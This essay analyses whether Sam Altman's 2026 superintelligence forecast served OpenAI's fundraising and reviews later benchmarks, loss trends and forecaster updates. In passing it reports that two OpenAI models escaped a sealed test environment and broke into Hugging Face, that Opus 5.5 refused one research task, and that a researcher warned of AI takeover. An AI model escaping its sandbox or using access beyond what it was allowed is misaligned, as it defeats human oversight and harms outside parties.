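Some of the investors Altman might have wanted to impress had not yet committed to OpenAI's funding round when he spoke. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Funding on Track to Top $100 Billion in Latest Round* (2026) appeared about four hours before his speech, at 8:33 a.m. in New Delhi on 19 February. A longer version by Ghaffary, Sisco and colleagues, *OpenAI funding on track to top US$100 bil in latest round*, puts the company's value at $730 billion before the new money and possibly more than $850 billion after it. Amazon might invest up to $50 billion and SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, up to $30 billion. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had discussed $20 billion. These companies expected to settle their amounts by the end of the month. Venture capital firms, sovereign wealth funds and other financial investors would come in later.

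Investors had put about $70 billion into OpenAI up to then, according to figures in eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’*, so this round would exceed all the earlier ones combined.

The day after the speech, Babu and Rooprai (2026), in *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030, source says*, reported for Reuters that the company was also preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion. Its revenue was $13 billion in 2025, against a projection of $10 billion, and it expected more than $280 billion by 2030. If the last figure is for 2030 alone, revenue would have to grow by about 85% a year for five years. At that steady rate, OpenAI would take in about $580 billion from 2026 to 2030, slightly less than the roughly $600 billion it planned to spend on compute, and it would also have salaries and other expenses to cover.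 It would therefore need outside funding for years even if it met its own revenue projection.

Altman had said in 2025 that OpenAI was committed to spending $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. The planned $600 billion was less than half of that, but the two figures may cover different periods, so they don't prove that OpenAI had cut its plans.

OpenAI's losses are harder to establish. The Reuters source said the company "spent" $8 billion in 2025. This probably means the cash it used beyond what it took in, because total costs of $8 billion would have left a profit of $5 billion. Rogelberg, in *Sam Altman was ‘0%’ excited to be a CEO*, gives a 2025 net loss of $38.5 billion, a figure from the technology writer Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the industry. Both numbers could be right, because a net loss can include accounting charges that use no cash. The Information reported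 that running the models cost four times as much in 2025 as in 2024, and that the share of revenue left after such direct costs fell from 40% to 33%. The only source on future losses is a weak one, the news feed of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, which put the first profit in 2029 at the earliest.

People had been asking about OpenAI's finances for months before the speech. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman sometimes wishes OpenAI were public* that an interviewer pressed Altman in November 2025 on how a company with OpenAI's revenue could support $1.4 trillion of commitments. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO* that OpenAI was in early talks that December to raise money at a valuation of $830 billion. The questions continued after the speech, when Estrada (2026) wrote in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives* that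 OpenAI had reportedly missed its target of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025.

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced the first $110 billion of a funding round on 27 February: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia. The round closed at $122 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

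Only $15 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI was firm. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the other $35 billion could depend on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching an AGI milestone. GeekWire then found that the filings let Amazon invest the $35 billion whenever it likes, but require it to do so if OpenAI lists its shares or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurs, a term whose definition the companies redacted. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," which GeekWire took as a sign that the redacted milestone was not AGI. But Altman was talking about deals that end when AGI is reached, so his answer doesn't rule out AGI as the event that triggers Amazon's payment.

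Amazon's obligation lapses on 31 December 2028, and Altman's data-centre claim also gives the end of 2028 as its date. This overlap is the closest thing to a financial reason for naming that year, but it is a weak one. Nobody outside the two companies knows what the milestone is, and Amazon would want to see OpenAI reach it, which a forecast can't demonstrate. The end of a calendar year is also a common contract deadline.

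OpenAI also had business interests in India. The day before the speech, it launched its OpenAI for India programme, with the conglomerate Tata Group as the first partner (OpenAI, 2026). Semafor's *India AI summit attracts money and rivals* (2026) described the summit as a place for making deals and reported that the two companies were working on data centres. On the day of the speech, Altman told reporters that India might be OpenAI's fastest-growing market and was "certainly the fastest for Codex", its coding tool, according to IANS's *India’s AI opportunity is amazing* (2026).

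The forecast served these aims to some extent. In the passage ANI quoted, Altman said that India was well placed to lead in AI and that "it's important to move quickly", then gave the forecast in his next sentence. He was thus presenting it to an Indian audience as a reason to hurry, and one way for India to hurry was to buy from OpenAI.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early November 2025 | Altman faces questions about how OpenAI can pay for $1.4 trillion of commitments | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
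| December 2025 | OpenAI holds early funding talks at a valuation of $830 billion | Rogelberg |
| 18 February 2026 | OpenAI launches OpenAI for India | OpenAI |
| 19 February, 8:33 in New Delhi | News that the round should pass $100 billion, at $730 billion before new money | Bloomberg |
| 19 February, 12:45 in New Delhi | Altman's slot at the summit, in which he makes the forecast | Digital Watch |
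| 20 February | News of the plan to spend about $600 billion on compute | Babu and Rooprai |
| 25 February | News that $35 billion from Amazon may depend on a listing or an AGI milestone | Reuters |
| 27 February | OpenAI announces $110 billion, at $730 billion before new money | OpenAI |
| 1 April | News that the round has closed at $122 billion, valuing OpenAI at $852 billion | Bloomberg |
| 29 April | Report of doubts that revenue can keep up with spending | Estrada |

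The forecast does not appear to have raised OpenAI's valuation. The valuation before new money was $730 billion both on the morning of the speech and eight days later, and the final $852 billion is that figure plus the $122 billion raised. Of the money raised, $110 billion came from three companies that Bloomberg had named before Altman went on stage. Nvidia invested $10 billion more than it had discussed, but a forty-second remark is unlikely to be the reason, since Nvidia sells OpenAI its chips and knows the business about as well as an outsider can. Amazon had a clearer motive to invest, because OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over eight years.

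This leaves about $12 billion from investors whom the speech could conceivably have swayed. The incentive argument could also still be made more loosely, by claiming that years of such statements, rather than this one in particular, led investors to value OpenAI at 56 times its annual revenue.

### Who made the argument

No prominent critic seems to have applied the incentive argument to the New Delhi speech itself. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East came closest, noting that Altman spoke as OpenAI was advancing a funding round and exploring a listing by late 2026, but it drew no conclusion from this. It also misreported "more than $100 billion" as the company's value, when that was the amount OpenAI hoped to raise.

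The general charge predated the speech by nearly a year. In March 2025 Barfield reported that many researchers saw the AI companies' claims about human-level AI as marketing spin, and added that such predictions "help justify" the hundreds of billions going into hardware and energy. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt told him that businesses had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Kersting thought that warnings served the companies too, because a company that calls its technology too dangerous for anyone else to operate makes everyone else dependent on it.

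Gary Marcus, a scientist and writer, has pressed the charge against Altman personally. In 2023 the two men sat together at a Senate hearing and urged politicians to consider regulating AI, according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025). By June 2025 they were trading insults online, as Wilkins describes in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic*. Altman had just published *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay in which he wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. Marcus wrote that Altman kept making "bigger and bigger promises" and asked whether Elizabeth Holmes had done the same. Altman wondered whether Marcus was a troll and said "we deliver", pointing to hundreds of millions of happy users.

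Holmes is a poor comparison. Her company, Theranos, collapsed after investigators found that its leaders had deceived investors about what its blood tests could already do, but OpenAI's users can see what ChatGPT does. Marcus accepted the commercial success and said he objected to hype about what the technology could do "today and in the near future". Only the near-future part of that objection applies to a forecast.

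Quartz made the financial point more directly when OpenAI was valued at $500 billion, arguing that the company's losses and the need to live up to that valuation left Altman "locked into promising the world". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), published seven weeks after the speech, complained that many of Altman's statements sounded like "hustles" or "pitches", though it acknowledged that he might mean what he said. Its example was *The Gentle Singularity*, not the speech.

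### What the argument would have to show

People who call the forecast marketing could mean that Altman does not believe it, that he believes it partly because it suits him, or merely that he would have made it in any case, so his making it tells us little. Each of these charges needs different evidence.

To show that Altman was insincere, a critic would need private evidence that contradicts his public statement, such as an email giving a much later date or internal plans that assumed nothing like superintelligence would arrive by 2028. No such document has come out. His other remarks that week were consistent with the speech. In his interview at the Indian Express event, he called the pace of development "stressful and anxiety-inducing", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026). But that interview was also public, so he could have been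 insincere there too.

OpenAI's own revenue projection gives the charge of insincerity a little support. The company projected $280 billion for 2030, which is less than Apple already takes in each year. That is modest for a company that expects to have, by 2028, an early version of technology that will run corporations better than their chief executives do. But investors like projections that don't depend on the most exciting outcome, and Altman had said only that this "may" happen. New technology can also take years to earn money, as Amodei argued at the same summit.

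If wishful thinking shaped Altman's forecast, his mistakes would tend to favor OpenAI, or his dates would move with the company's need for cash. There are hints that his mistakes favor OpenAI. In New Delhi he gave its model a higher First Proof score than the company did. The Quartz article takes its title from his 2019 remark that the most successful people he knew "believe in themselves almost to the point of delusion", and someone who admires that trait may well have it. There is less evidence that his dates moved with the need for cash, since his forecast hardly changed between September 2025 and February 2026, while OpenAI went from defending its spending plans to closing a record funding round.

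The charge of weak testimony is much easier to support, because it requires no guess about what Altman thinks, only that he would probably have said the same thing if superintelligence were a long way off. Some invented figures show how much a statement's value as evidence depends on whether the speaker would have made it anyway. If there was a 90% chance that Altman would make the forecast with superintelligence two years away, and an 80% chance that he would make it otherwise, hearing it should multiply the odds by nine-eighths. Somebody who started at 3%, the estimate from the record of failed predictions, would move to about 3.4%. If an engineer with the same access but no financial stake had a 60% chance of making the forecast with superintelligence two years away, and a 5% chance otherwise, hearing it from the engineer should multiply the odds by twelve and move the same listener from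 3% to about 27%.

OpenAI's financial incentive is a good reason not to rely on Altman's word, but people who make this argument sometimes take it too far. The evidence he pointed to, such as the mathematics, doesn't depend on his word, because anyone with the training can check it. The incentive does affect this evidence to some extent, because OpenAI chooses which results to publish. It had much less choice with First Proof, where other people had picked the problems.

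The forecast's timing supports none of the three charges. OpenAI was defending its commitments in November, opening funding talks in December and closing the round in spring, and it planned to spend heavily until 2030, so a critic could have found a deal close to any forecast. Altman also did not choose the week, because the Indian government set the date of the summit. A better test would compare his statements when OpenAI needed money with those when it did not, but there have been few periods when it did not.

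### Replies to the argument

Altman may be spending the money because he believes the forecast. When the investor Brad Gerstner questioned him about OpenAI's commitments in November 2025, Altman called them a "forward bet" on growth and said one reason was that "AI that can automate science will create huge value", according to Samaa TV. If his belief created the need for money, the need cannot explain the belief. OpenAI's history gives this some support, because its charter made AGI the company's purpose in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, although OpenAI needed funds then too.

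This is a good answer to the charge of insincerity but a weaker one to the charge of wishful thinking, because each new commitment makes it harder to change course, whatever the reason for the first one. A chief executive who has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres will find it very hard to recognise that he needs fewer of them. Nor does it answer the charge that the forecast is weak evidence, since a sincere man with a company to fund would have made the speech regardless.

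Defenders of the forecast can also point to people with other interests who give similar dates. Amodei had named dates as early as Altman's, but he is weak support because Anthropic also raises money from investors, and by May both it and OpenAI were reportedly preparing to list their shares. Hassabis is a better test because Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which can fund it from advertising profits. In New Delhi he gave the latest date of the three men, as the incentive argument would predict, though three people are a tiny sample. Later in the year, however, he shortened his estimate for AGI to two or three years, even though Alphabet could still fund DeepMind. Something other than fundraising must have changed his estimate, most likely what he was seeing in the models.

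The sceptics also have interests. LeCun's company needs investors who doubt that LLMs will be enough, and Marcus's public standing rests on years of saying that the technology is too flawed to do what Altman promises. This doesn't make them wrong, but anyone who discounts Altman's word because of his interests has to discount theirs too. Because the truth need not lie midway between the two sides, the forecast should be judged on the proofs, robots and benchmarks.

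### What Altman said afterwards

On 3 May 2026, Marcus accused Altman of a "bait-and-switch" (Marcus 2026, *Altman's bait-and-switch*). He used the phrase to introduce a post by another user, who wrote that Altman "basically admits he's been running a confidence game for years" about the singularity and had changed course when it became inconvenient. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves so fast that people can no longer understand or control it.

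They were probably reacting to a post on X in which Altman said that OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate" people, not to build "entities to replace them". This is an inference from the post's subject and timing. Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* reports that Altman also called "jobs doomerism" "likely long-term wrong". In the words Neowin quotes, Altman does not admit to a confidence game.

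Altman's remarks in May were not much of a switch either. In *AI's big messaging pivot*, the economist Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, called the change "more evolution than revolution" and quoted Altman saying in 2024 that he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". Altman had also told the audience in New Delhi that people always find new and better things to do when technology disrupts jobs. He did not withdraw the forecast in May. He was talking about what OpenAI wants its systems to be for, while the forecast was about what they will be able to do. Still, Marcus had noticed a real tension, because Altman said in February that a superintelligence would eventually do his own job better than he could, and such a system seems like an entity that could replace people.

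Smith thought the gentler message made commercial sense. American voters had turned sharply against AI, politicians were discussing state control of the laboratories, and OpenAI may have seen a chance to look friendlier than Anthropic, whose chief executive kept predicting mass unemployment. Later that month Altman told the head of Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact, having expected it to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs predictions*, mentioned this alongside the two companies' plans to list their shares. But Altman also had an honest reason to change his mind. Rogelberg cites the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, which had found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations, or in how long people stayed unemployed,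 in jobs highly exposed to AI. Altman's statements in May fit a sales motive and a sincere change of mind about equally well.

One weakness of the incentive argument is that a sales motive can explain nearly anything Altman says. A forecast of superintelligence can be called salesmanship because it excites investors, and reassurance about jobs can be called salesmanship because it calms voters. Statements that hurt OpenAI's interests are a better test of his motives.

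Altman's next well-known remark did OpenAI no harm. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the Relentless podcast on 25 July, adding that it would be "hugely positive" (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) mentioned the break-in directly under the headline. Riemer and Peter, academics at the University of Sydney, argued that Altman was wrong, and an expert interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*) said that the break-in did not prove him right. Of everything Altman said after February, this remark fits a sales motive best, though a sincere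 enthusiast might easily have said the same. It was enthusiastic, nobody could test it, and it drew attention to how powerful OpenAI's models were when people might have asked how well the company controlled them.

In September Altman took positions that are harder to explain as selling. Hours after Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced AI, Altman backed him. He also told Fortune's editor-in-chief that OpenAI was unlikely to list its shares in 2026, because "everything happening with safety" made it "an ill-advised moment to go public". He said the industry could not push much further on capabilities without more progress on understanding what models are doing and making them follow human values. IANS's *Sam Altman backs call for slower AI development* (2026) reports these remarks from the interview. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety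 concerns* (2026) presents the interview as an argument that safety, not business pressure, must set the pace.

Putting off a listing would delay raising money from the public, and it could also delay Amazon's remaining $35 billion investment, since GeekWire describes OpenAI's public filing as one of the two events that would oblige Amazon to pay it. But Altman had other reasons to avoid a listing. He had said the previous December that he was "0%" excited about running a public company. A listing would also have required OpenAI to publish its accounts when people already doubted that its revenue could cover its spending, and safety is a more attractive reason to give for a delay. OpenAI could afford to wait because it had raised $122 billion in the spring, most of it from three large companies.

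The pause that OpenAI says it made the same month is better evidence. According to webindia123's *I love people more* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked on safety and security, "despite the competitive cost". A company interested only in sales would not halt work on its best models while its rivals caught up, unless it expected the reputation for caution to be worth more than the lost time. The public has only OpenAI's account of how long the pause lasted and how far it set the company back. Still, the pause fits a sales motive worse than anything else in Altman's later record, and it fits his warnings in New Delhi well.

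At the end of November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI said it would sooner give up on superintelligence than let people lose control of their future to it, webindia123 reports. That is an odd message for investors who may have bought shares in the hope of superintelligence. Yet a shared limit would hold back OpenAI's competitors too, which would suit a company that wanted to slow down without falling behind. OpenAI also suggested measuring intelligence partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, and had decided to publish its own progress on that measure. Kersting could add that a company asking for limits on superintelligence is advertising that it can nearly build it. The proposal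 fits both a sales motive and real alarm, and observers will be able to tell them apart only if OpenAI accepts a limit that binds it more tightly than its rivals.

Altman combined the promise and the warning in a podcast released on 6 December by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" and talked about space elevators, nanobots and an end to the common cold, according to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. In the same conversation he said he was not very confident people would be safe if a company let AI improve itself without human input. He wanted limits on how fast and how far this self-improvement could go, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that he wanted the laboratories to agree on them.

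The space elevators fit a sales motive better than the limits do, and two of Altman's other remarks hardly fit it at all. He said he could not make a confident prediction even about 2029, and that AI would push prices down so far that GDP might fall while people's lives improved. Falling prices would be awkward for a company that hopes to multiply its revenue twentyfold by 2030.

Altman had also said in July that humanity was in the singularity, then in December that it was on the eve of it. A salesman would be unlikely to postpone a promised event, and a careful forecaster would have explained the change. Altman most likely uses "singularity" loosely, which is a reason to be wary of reading much into his use of "superintelligence" too, whether or not he has a financial motive.

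## Later measurements and independent forecasts

By December 2026, ten months into Altman's "couple of years", the evidence was more favourable to his forecast than when he made it. AI models had improved quickly at paid work and research, and several forecasters had moved their predicted dates earlier. But no test came close to showing that a system could run a major company better than any executive, and the best test of experimental research covered only part of a scientist's work.

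### Paid work

A chief executive's work is hard to test quickly, but researchers can test the kind of work that executives pay other people to do. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include game development, product design, architecture and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took more than 100 hours.

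An AI agent receives the client's brief and the files the professional worked from. Trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The agent's score, called the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which it did at least as well as the professional. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six projects in 240, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that most such work was still far beyond AI.

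Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, 41.3%, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same page lists 21.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so about half of the year's improvement came from Claude Fable 5.2.

A score of 41.3% probably understates how close Fable 5.2 is to an ordinary freelancer. A second freelancer of equal skill who did all 240 projects would not score 100% either, because evaluators would sometimes prefer the original work. But matching an ordinary freelancer is a much lower standard than Altman's, which was outperforming any executive.

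The choice of projects widens the gap. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with other people and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. These exclusions are sensible for a benchmark, but they remove most of what a chief executive does. The agent also starts from a brief someone else wrote, and deciding what the brief should be is a large part of running a company.

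Fable 5.2 has one ability that resembles management. According to Anthropic, it can coordinate more than a thousand subordinate AI agents and keep loosely defined engineering work going for days. The resemblance is limited because managing people also involves handling resignations, factions and requests for more pay, which don't arise with these agents.

The speed of the rise is better evidence for Altman's forecast than the level it reached, because the forecast depended on how fast such figures would change. In February 2026 a sceptic could have cited the original 2.5% as a sign that AI was nearly useless for whole projects, and would have been right about the models of the time.

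### Research

Altman's other example was a system that does better research than the best scientists. AI had settled famous open problems in mathematics by the end of 2026, but in most sciences people must also decide which experiments are worth the money. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models make such decisions in AI research, the field that matters most to Altman's argument about a fast takeoff.

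They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal tests the designing and interpreting with eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that no model can train on them. In a similar task that they wrote but did not use, the researcher has about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages, and must choose the 500 million that will best train a small language model.

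The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and another AI agent writes all the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports back. The model then proposes the next experiment, and this continues until it has used 40 hours of the chip's time or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to attempt the tasks under the same limits and with the same coding agent. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

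The main measure is how much computing each side needs to reach the same result. If the human needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. On this measure, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results vary enormously between tasks and there are only eight tasks. Opus 5.5 refused to do one, so its figure is based on seven. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's.

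The efficiency of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration in the models' final scores, regardless of how much computing was used. Those scores had doubled every 14.6 months since 2023.

By February 2028, 16 months at the faster rate would make the best model about 90 times as efficient as the human standard, while final scores, at the slower rate, would only slightly more than double. A laboratory short of chips will care about efficiency, because a more efficient researcher has the same effect as a larger data centre. The slower trend is more relevant to Altman's comparison with the best scientists, since people judge scientists mainly by what they find.

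Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having an AI model classify 540 of the models' submissions. It found none with a component new to the scientific literature. They checked about 1,600 more experiments from the best runs, including failures, with the same result. The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 72% combined existing components, 20% tuned a standard recipe and 8% changed an existing component. Evidently a researcher can do well on TasteVal without inventing anything. That makes it a poor guide to how good the best scientists are, since they are famous mostly for work that required invention.

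In another experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, because real research seldom comes with a clean measure of success. The efficiency of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human standard. The comparison is unfair to the model because the experts knew how their work would be scored, and with only four tasks the drop could be chance, though a drop is what one would expect. Another weakness was that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was luck, whereas the strongest human experts measured the random variation at the start and ignored any smaller gains.

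TasteVal differs most from Altman's example in that someone else chose the model's problems. Choosing an important problem that can be solved now is probably what most distinguishes a great scientist from a competent one, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not test this. Their result supports the more modest claim that by October 2026 a model could match or beat experienced researchers at working through a well-defined problem in its own field.

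### Pretraining loss

Altman made his forecast conditional on OpenAI's "current trajectory". In November 2026, the company's chief scientist published figures for part of that trajectory, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity is another way to express loss. A model with a perplexity of three is as unsure of the next token as if it had to choose among three equally likely ones. Pachocki thinks pretraining loss is the best single guide to progress, because most other techniques draw on intelligence that pretraining has already produced.

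The evaluation organisation METR analysed the figures, which cover 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, OpenAI's models improved more on this measure in the nine months after Altman's speech than in the three years before it.

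The break comes in the month Altman spoke, when he could see models that the public could not. He may have known what was coming, but a less dramatic explanation fits the data equally well. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Two years of ordinary research would then have produced their gains all at once, in a model that appeared around March 2026. gw does not claim to be certain, but calls this the hypothesis that any more exciting one has to beat.

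If gw is right, the rate before February was unusually low and the rate after it won't last. Averaging METR's two rates over the whole period since GPT-3.5 gives roughly 0.045 a year, which is about double the old pace but a much smaller acceleration.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists their general capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer made the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

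A sudden improvement in loss can also occur without a similar improvement in other measures. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a research note in which METR staff try to explain why OpenAI's perplexity broke its trend when two broad capability indices did not. They suggest that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. By early December, the sevenfold acceleration had not produced a matching jump in general ability.

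The figures support Altman's premise that the trajectory was steep, but even a reliable sevenfold acceleration would be hard to turn into a date for superintelligence. A lower loss means that a model predicts OpenAI's code better, and there is no known loss at which a system becomes able to run a company or outdo the best scientists.

### The data-centre claim in numbers

Altman did not specify a unit of intellectual capacity in his data-centre claim, so anyone checking it has to choose one. The following calculation illustrates how much the result depends on that choice, and is not an estimate.

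If *H* AI chips are in service and each can run *k* human-equivalent minds, data centres contain *H* × *k* minds. These match *N* people in number when *k* = *N*/*H*. In July 2026, New York Times reporters, citing the research group Epoch AI, put the number of chips at about 20 million, in a passage reproduced in the chip-industry newsletter *Weekly*.

With 8.2 billion people in the world, parity requires *k* = 410, so each chip would have to match the intellectual capacity of 410 people. If "intellectual capacity" means the capacity to do research, however, parity requires only *k* = 0.5, or two chips for each of the world's very roughly 10 million researchers.

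The reporters also expected the number of chips to double about every nine months. At that rate, there would be about 187 million by the end of 2028, and *k* could be much lower. The table adds a third definition, which counts only 40 hours of each person's thinking a week, because a chip can work for all 168 hours.

| What counts as human capacity | Minds to match | *k* with 20 million chips | *k* with 187 million chips |
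|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody, all the time | 8.2 billion | 410 | 44 |
| Everybody, 40 hours a week | 1.95 billion | 98 | 10 |
| Researchers only | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The number of chips is uncertain. Epoch AI usually measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to do the same work. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported Epoch AI's January figure. Another Epoch AI analysis estimated that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and had about 16 million running. Newer chips each count as more than one H100-equivalent, so the newspaper's 20 million may be a count of physical chips or an older figure in different units. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most of its ranges is about twice the bottom.

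Most of those chips also don't run the most capable models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than four million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Counting only those, *k* would have to be more than 2,000 for the whole population and more than 2.5 for researchers. The chip count makes a big difference to *k*, but switching from the whole population to researchers changes it by a factor of 820, and better data on chips can't settle which group to use.

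The value of *k* is even harder to estimate. Chips can produce text for many users at once, and much faster than people write, so *k* might be in the hundreds for a job that a model does as well as a person, but it is zero for a job the model can't do, no matter how many chips there are. Fable 5.2 fell short on 59% of the freelance projects, so *k* varies even within office work. In December 2028, there will probably be reasonable definitions under which the claim is true and others under which it is false.

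### Whether forecasters moved towards Altman's date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published by two of the group's members a week before Altman's speech, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. If that continued, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in training compute to delay it further. The people most closely associated with forecasts of very early superintelligence were therefore slightly more cautious than Altman that week, although February 2028 falls within their transition period, so his "early versions" might fit their timeline.

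They then moved their dates earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is defined as AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. One reason for the change was that the length of coding task that models could complete was doubling faster than the forecasters had thought. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that by August their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

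Jaffe and Sherburn ran the model with Kokotajlo's August assumptions and got a median date of mid-2030 for superintelligence. When they replaced his assumption about research taste with the faster rate from TasteVal, the median moved to late 2028, close to Altman's dates, and the chance of superintelligence before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. They call the exercise a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the three-month doubling continues and that models get better at choosing problems as fast as they do at designing experiments.

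The biggest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning roughly an AI that a company would choose on its own over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

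A Superhuman AI Researcher is nearly the same as Altman's example of the scientist, but limited to one science. Altman gave no year for that ability, so by November the AI Futures Project was making a bolder forecast than he had made in New Delhi.

METR's estimate also bears on Altman's argument for a faster takeoff, because if AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, the process he described had begun. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a LessWrong thread that was still growing after METR's report, offers another explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, and coding agents were then too weak to have caused the speedup. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models doubled in a similar way in late 2025, so they may have received the same benefit from reinforcement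 learning a year later. In that case, the doubling would be a one-time increase in speed and little evidence that AI was improving itself.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, accepted METR's estimate but drew a narrower conclusion from it than the AI Futures Project did. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) greatly shortened his timeline for fully automated AI research but was less sure that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. For that to happen, more capable AI has to do more research work, the extra work has to produce more research even if the supply of chips stays the same, and the research has to make AI more capable again. He thought the evidence had strengthened the case for each step, but that a shortage of chips for experiments could still keep the extra work from producing more research.

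Jaffe and Sherburn found a similar weak point when they put their results into an economic model. Progress could sustain itself across most of the plausible range of assumptions if AI directed every experiment and laboratories spent nothing on human researchers. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, progress could sustain itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

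Other people changed their minds that month too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought very rapid progress could lead to an AI takeover within six to 12 months, and called for a pause. Mowshowitz also notes that there were many sceptics.

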